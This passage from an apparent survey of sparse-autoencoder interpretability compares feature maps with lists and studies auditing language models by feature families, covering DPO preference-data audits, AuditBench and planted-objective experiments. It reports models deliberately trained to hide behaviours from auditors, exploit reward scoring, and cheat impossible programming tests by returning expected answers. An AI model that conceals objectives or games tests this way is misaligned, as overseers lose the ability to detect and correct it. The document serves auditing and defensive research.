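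A ranked list works better than a map for sorting features by a number, such as how strongly they fire on a passage or how much they changed during training. A map can show that number as color, but the reader has to search for the brightest dots. A list is also better for finding the relatives of a known feature, because it gives the true nearest neighbors in order, while the closest dots on a map may not be the nearest neighbors.

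Maps should be most useful when the user wants to know what a dictionary contains and has no particular target. *Sequential/Spatial, a Survey of Interactive Information Retrieval Methods* (2019) describes the same advantage for document collections, where clustered displays let people see what was there before deciding what to look for. Users can also find something unexpected on a map while looking for something else, as several ConceptViz users reported. However, a nested list of named families gives a similar overview in less space.

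The available measurements come from document search and mostly favor lists. In 2013, Petersen, Lioma and Simonsen compared ranked lists of web search results with graphs showing the links between results. Search sessions were faster and more precise with the lists, according to the summary in *On the Estimation and Use of Statistical Modelling in Information Retrieval* (2019), but the user study had only ten participants.

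*Assessing Visualization Techniques for the Search Process in Digital Libraries* (2013) describes an early test of InfoSky, a 2002 system that mapped documents by both their similarity and their place in a hierarchy. People took significantly longer to complete retrieval tasks with it than with an ordinary folder tree. The proposed explanation, that they were used to trees, is plausible, but users of feature maps will be used to trees too.

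Both studies measured retrieval, where maps should be weakest. Discovery is harder to score, and the 2019 survey found that most of the important work on exploratory search consisted of position papers or studies that did not compare lists with spatial displays. None of the feature maps described above was published with such a comparison either. The evidence that maps help people discover unexpected features is therefore limited to examples and users' impressions, whereas some indirect measurements support using search to find a named feature.

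A fair test would give three groups of people the same features and labels, but one group would use a search box, another a nested list and the third a map. Each group would be asked to find a named feature and to describe the main contents of the dictionary. The test would also measure whether they noticed an unusual feature that the researchers had chosen beforehand and not mentioned.

### Rare and isolated features

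A map can hide features with no close relatives, which are the hardest to find in other ways. UMAP has no noise class, and step 2 gives every feature a link of full weight to its nearest neighbor, however distant. An isolated feature may therefore end up at the edge of an unrelated island, so a dot inside an island is not necessarily a typical member of it. A dot that stands alone is still worth inspecting, and Jeon and colleagues count finding outliers among UMAP's strengths.

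The clusters drawn over the map can further hide isolated features. ConceptViz assigns every feature to a cluster, and even at the finest level a five-word name covers about 180 features, so one odd feature will almost never affect the name. Concept Explorer's coarser levels show only landmarks, so most isolated features become visible only after the user opens the right region. SAE Semantic Explorer omits any feature that matches none of the listed concepts.

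Anthropic's 2023 map was better at handling features that fit no family. Its clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, could leave features out of every family, but the list beside the map still included them. Bricken and colleagues ordered that list by running a one-dimensional UMAP on the unclustered features together with a representative member of each cluster. The list therefore shows each unclustered feature near the families it most resembles, without implying that it belongs to one of them.

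Rarely firing features are a separate problem, because they can have many close neighbors, and isolated features can fire constantly. An ordinary map doesn't show how often a feature fires. Bricken and colleagues found that many of their dictionaries had two groups of features. In one dictionary, features in the more active group fired about once in 100,000 tokens, and those in the less active group about once in ten million. The researchers' informal impression was that almost all features in the more active group were interpretable and almost none in the less active group were. They suspect the less active group is a by-product of training. Coloring the dots by firing frequency would help readers avoid wasting time on that group and let them search for rare but meaningful features.

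Some rare concepts have no dot on the map because the dictionary has no feature for them. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary is more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency reaches roughly one divided by the number of live features. For the largest Sonnet dictionary, that is about once in 12 million tokens. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. The model may represent the rest through combinations of broader features.

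## Auditing with families instead of lists of features

An auditor has to find unwanted behavior in a model or its training data without being told what to look for, whereas someone browsing a dictionary can stop at whatever looks interesting. Auditors have time to test only a few suspicions properly, so which entries they see first matters.

Families shorten the list, since reading 814 summaries at a minute each would take under 14 hours. They also provide context. A feature labeled "requests for instructions" looks harmless among cooking features and less so among features for explosives. A family can also combine changes that are each too small to notice. But grouping can hide one alarming feature in an otherwise harmless family.

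### What averaging gains and loses

Suppose an auditor measures how much each feature's firing differs between two models. Let $z_i$ be the change in feature $i$, in standard deviations of its noise. If a family has $n$ features and the noise in any two of them has correlation $\rho$, the family's average change, in standard deviations of its own noise, is

$$Z = \frac{\sum_i z_i}{\sqrt{n\,(1 + (n-1)\rho)}}$$

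For a family of 25 features, this gives:

| What changed | $Z$ with independent noise | $Z$ with $\rho = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature, by 1 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| One feature, by 5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

In a list of single features, the small changes in the first row would not stand out, because about a third of all features change by at least 1 from noise alone. The single large change in the second row would be near the top of that list, but the family average hides it.

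For families built from co-activation, the gain from averaging is probably closer to the last column. Their members fire on the same text, so an unusual sample of text affects many of them at once.

### Scoring families on preference data

*Anatomy of Post-Training* uses families to audit the preference data that shapes a model's behavior. Each entry has a prompt and two responses, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The model can learn any trait that tends to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones, including habits nobody meant to reward.

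The researchers audited Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 such pairs. They used a dictionary of about 65,000 features for a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been trained on example conversations but not yet with DPO. The main text and the appendix differ on the dictionary's layer and training text. The researchers wanted to find whole behaviors, so they grouped the features to counter feature splitting.

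Their feature-conditioned pipeline starts with the 814 families from normalized mutual information and Leiden clustering. It then looks for parts of the dataset where the preference labels favor or disfavor each family:

1. For each pair of responses, add up how often each family's features fire in both responses together.
2. Use these totals to sort the pairs into 512 clusters by topic, leaving out the 5% of pairs with the least activity.
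3. Give each feature a score of 1 if it fires on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one, −1 for the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The family's score $u$ is the average over its features.
4. Compare the family's average score inside a cluster with its average over the rest of the data:

$$\Delta = \bar{u}_{\text{inside}} - \bar{u}_{\text{outside}}$$

5. Repeat the comparison on two halves of the data. Keep results with the same sign in both halves, and rank them by the smaller of the two effects.

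Steps 1 and 2 ignore which response was chosen, because otherwise the clusters would already reflect the preference that step 4 is supposed to detect. Subtracting the outside average removes differences that occur across the whole dataset. For instance, if chosen responses are usually longer, many features will have more chances to fire in them.

Suppose a refusal family scores −0.30 on dangerous requests and −0.05 elsewhere. Then $\Delta$ is −0.25, which suggests that the labels discourage refusals more on dangerous requests than on other prompts.

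There are about 417,000 combinations of a family and a cluster, compared with about 34 million if single features were used. That is still far too many to read, so the ranking matters a great deal. The sign check in step 5 is weak because a combination with no real effect passes it about half the time. Ranking by the smaller effect does more to remove flukes.

This pipeline can easily miss a lone feature. In a family of 40, one feature can change the family's score by at most 0.025. The pipeline does not score features outside the 814 families, and its default ranking hides families with fewer than ten members. These choices make sense for finding broad patterns in a dataset, but they would be risky in a search for one rare and dangerous behavior.

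### Adding the context of the prompt

An auditor cannot tell from a global refusal score whether training on the data would give a model good judgment. Rewarding refusals may be desirable when the requests are dangerous, but it makes a model less useful when they are ordinary requests for advice. The second, prompt-conditioned pipeline in *Anatomy of Post-Training* separates these cases.

It uses different families from the first, in two sets. One set groups features that fire on similar prompts, and the other groups features whose firing changes in similar ways between the rejected and chosen responses. The researchers formed both sets by compressing the firing records to 128 dimensions and applying k-means. For each prompt family, they selected the prompts where it was most active and compared the response changes there with those in the rest of the data. The result is a hypothesis such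 as "on prompts about physics, the data rewards flattery".

This pipeline drops features that appear in fewer than 200 examples, or about 0.08% of the dataset. That removes a lot of noise, but it also makes the audit miss behaviors rarer than this cutoff.

GPT-5 mini summarized the clusters from randomly chosen examples. For the 512 topic clusters, the labeling model received the 30 prompts nearest the center and 20 chosen at random. The summaries help the auditor find things in the viewer but don't affect the scores.

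### Findings in the Dolci data

The feature-conditioned pipeline found examples that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests. The prompt-conditioned pipeline found narrower problems: flattery in answers to physics questions, knowledge about AI benchmarks, invented links in answers on sensitive topics, and fan fiction about flatulence. To check whether the model had learned these behaviors, the researchers tested it before and after DPO:

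| Test | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses on safety benchmarks | 15.7% | 21.7% |
| Naming a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% |
| Links that did not work, in 100 responses | 37 | 412 |
| Praise for a physics question (1–7) | 1.32 | 2.18 |
| Typical content of the fan fiction (1–7) | 3.26 | 3.87 |

This is the study's best evidence that families are useful for auditing, because the tests measure what the model wrote and do not depend on the dictionary. However, the researchers browsed the clusters by hand and chose these examples as some of the most interesting and egregious. They do not report an overall success rate for the summaries, so an auditor cannot tell how many false leads to expect.

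The model's compliance with harmless requests also rose, from 89% to 99%, so DPO made it more willing to help in general. Harmful responses also became more common in two OLMo models after DPO on Dolci, and in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a different preference dataset, so the problem is not unique to Dolci.

The physics result shows the value of context, because someone who looked only at general tests of sycophancy would probably have missed what the model was learning from the physics data. The model scored high on those tests before DPO, and its score changed only slightly afterward. The researchers also found little sycophantic data outside the physics cluster.

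An auditor should not assume that deleting a suspicious cluster will solve the problem. When the researchers removed the benchmark cluster from the data and retrained, the model named the benchmark 28% of the time, compared with 25% when the cluster was left in. Removing the fan fiction cluster also failed to help, with a score of 3.91 instead of 3.87. The researchers suggest that related examples elsewhere in the data had taught the same behavior. The clusters may also have missed some direct examples.

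Removing 5% of the examples did reduce harmful responses, from 21.7% to 15.6%. The family helped the researchers identify the safety problem, but they chose which examples to remove using a more targeted tool, a direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts.

In a separate experiment on formatting, researchers used single features for bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and dashes to filter the data or adjust the training reward. Single features had fewer side effects on untargeted formatting than other tools did, but they also reduced formatting less overall. One likely reason is that the dictionary has different features for bold text in different contexts. Using the whole family might catch more of them, though less precisely, but the study did not test this.

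### How well the predictions fit

In a broader test of the two pipelines, the researchers gave Dolci prompts to the model before and after DPO and measured how much each family's firing changed in the responses. They compared these changes with the ones predicted from the preference data. $R^2$, the share of the variation in actual changes that the predictions account for, was 0.9 for the feature-conditioned pipeline and 0.58 for the prompt-conditioned one. The researchers expected the second value to be lower because the prompt clusters often cover only about 0.1% of the data.

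The high $R^2$ of 0.9 suggests that the preference data contains most of the information needed to predict which families will change. But it does not test the summaries. The researchers measured both the predictions and the outcomes in the same families, so the fit would be the same even if GPT-5 mini had labeled the families incorrectly. The prompts also came from Dolci, so the test does not show whether the predictions hold for other kinds of prompts.

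The fit does not show that grouping helped, either. *Anatomy of Post-Training* gives no $R^2$ for ungrouped features, which might fit just as well. Suppose each feature's actual change is proportional to its predicted change, plus independent noise. Averaging over random families reduces the variation in the predictions and the noise by the same factor, so $R^2$ stays about the same as for single features. It rises only if the features in a family have similar predicted changes, because averaging then reduces the noise more than the variation in the predictions. Comparing $R^2$ for single features, random families and the real families would show how much the grouping contributed.

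### Audits with single features

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. They then had four teams investigate the model, and three discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The result shows that an audit can uncover a hidden objective, but not how much the features contributed, because the auditors could use behavioral tests and data analysis as well as a feature dictionary.

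AuditBench makes it easier to compare tools, because an AI agent does the investigating and can repeat it many times. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations or subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behavior with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The stricter method, KTO, also penalizes examples of confessions. The combinations give 56 models.

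The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and another model judged whether any of them was correct. Each combination of tool and target had 16 runs.

The SAE tool gave the investigator a filtered list of features. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each target on 50 fixed prompts and recorded the 50 strongest features at every token in layer 50. They used a public dictionary for the original Llama model, so a newly taught behavior might not have had a feature of its own. Two filters, both using Haiku 4.5, shortened the list:

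- The first removed features for syntax and other low-level patterns.
- The second scored whether the features at a token formed a coherent cluster, and removed tokens that scored below 0.4.

The second filter adds a little grouping to what is otherwise a list of single features. It requires the features at a token to share a theme but does not summarize that theme. It could remove an important clue if one relevant feature fired among several unrelated ones. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the cutoff by testing on 12 of the models, where lower values let in too much noise and higher ones removed too many tokens.

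The SAE tool helped little on any type of target. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target's internal activity. It had a helper model write many text openings, which the target continued outside its usual chat format. Two similar tools, which also used a helper model to write the inputs, reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

The SAE tool did help with a model that expressed skepticism toward AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The investigator found the behavior in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE tool, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. Two of the tools with a helper model reached 15 of 16. The SAE tool's list included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of governmental systems, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. Several related labels pointed to the right topic, as a good family summary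 might have done, although no single label revealed the behavior. This model was one of the 12 that the researchers had used to develop the tools, so the result may be too favorable.

In another case, the features were relevant but the investigator did not use them. The target had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The list included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for this kind of cheating. A family summary such as "programming contests" would have been even vaguer, so grouping would probably not have helped here.

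Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference between finding evidence and using it the "tool-to-agent gap", and they suggest it may narrow as agents improve. Families might also narrow it by giving the agent less to read. But if the main difficulty is coming up with the right hypothesis, a shorter list of broader descriptions could widen the gap.

### A single planted feature and a political cluster

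A later audit found one problem through a single feature and another through a group of features. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) trained one dictionary on four models together and used it to describe a fifth. They then trained a second dictionary on what the first could not reconstruct in the fifth model, so the second should mostly capture what is unusual about that model.

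To test this against a known answer, they planted three odd objectives in versions of Mistral and Qwen: promoting a fictional dessert brand, Ptolemaic astronomy and the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six runs, the top-ranked feature in the second dictionary matched the planted objective. An ordinary SAE and a dictionary shared between two models both failed this test on Mistral. When one feature stands out this clearly, an auditor does not need a family, and averaging the feature with its neighbors could lower its rank.

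The audit of ordinary Qwen2.5 had no planted answer. Wu and Che found a cluster of features related to emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and law-and-order arguments that give less weight to individual rights. Steering the model along this cluster changed how often it refused political prompts and how often it used law-and-order framing, but did not change its responses to 100 unrelated prompts. This supports a causal link between the cluster and the model's political responses, but Wu and Che did not test whether steering along the cluster's strongest feature alone would have worked as well.

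These results only suggest that lists are better for narrow planted objectives and families for broader tendencies, because the two audits differed in much more than the number of features involved. Wu and Che also point out that the Qwen finding is relative to the other four models. A feature can look unusual simply because those models lack it.

### A direct test of lists against families

No published audit appears to have compared a list of features with families from the same dictionary. *Anatomy of Post-Training* has no list, and AuditBench has no named families. Their results can't be combined into a fair comparison because the two use different models, tasks and measures of success.

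AuditBench's models, agent and evaluation code are public, so researchers could use them for a direct test. They would build the families from ordinary text before looking at any hidden behavior, then give investigators the same targets, chat access and time limit with one of four displays:

- **List:** single features with their labels, ranked by how much their firing differs from the original Llama model.
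- **Families:** the same features grouped into families with summaries, ranked by average change. Investigators can open a family to see its members.
- **Random families:** groups of the same sizes as the real families, with summaries by the same language model.
- **Families plus outliers:** the second display, with a short list of the single features that changed most.

The random families would show whether any benefit comes from grouping related features or from having fewer entries. The last display might combine the advantages of the first two with little extra work. If the noise is normally distributed, only about four of 65,536 features would change by more than four standard deviations by chance. An auditor could read all the features above that cutoff in a few minutes, including any in a harmless-looking family or in no family.

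AI investigators should also have the same limit on how much text they can read with every display, since families could otherwise win by including longer descriptions. The 12 models that Sheshadri and colleagues used for tuning should not count toward the result. That leaves 44 models with 16 runs each, or 704 runs per display. With success rates around 35%, the difference between two displays would vary by chance by about 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of several points.

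The main measure would be how often investigators identify the hidden behavior, and the second would be the number of false leads. Researchers should separately check whether each display contained enough evidence to find the behavior. If the family display contains the evidence but investigators miss it, the summaries may need work. If the evidence is in the list but not in the family display, grouping has hidden it.

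The targets should include both behaviors that change many features slightly and behaviors that change one feature a lot. Averaging should favor families for the first kind and lists for the second, so the overall result would depend on the proportion of each. Reporting results separately for each kind would be more useful to an auditor than a single average. A smaller version with human auditors would also be worthwhile, because people tire of long lists and an AI agent may not.
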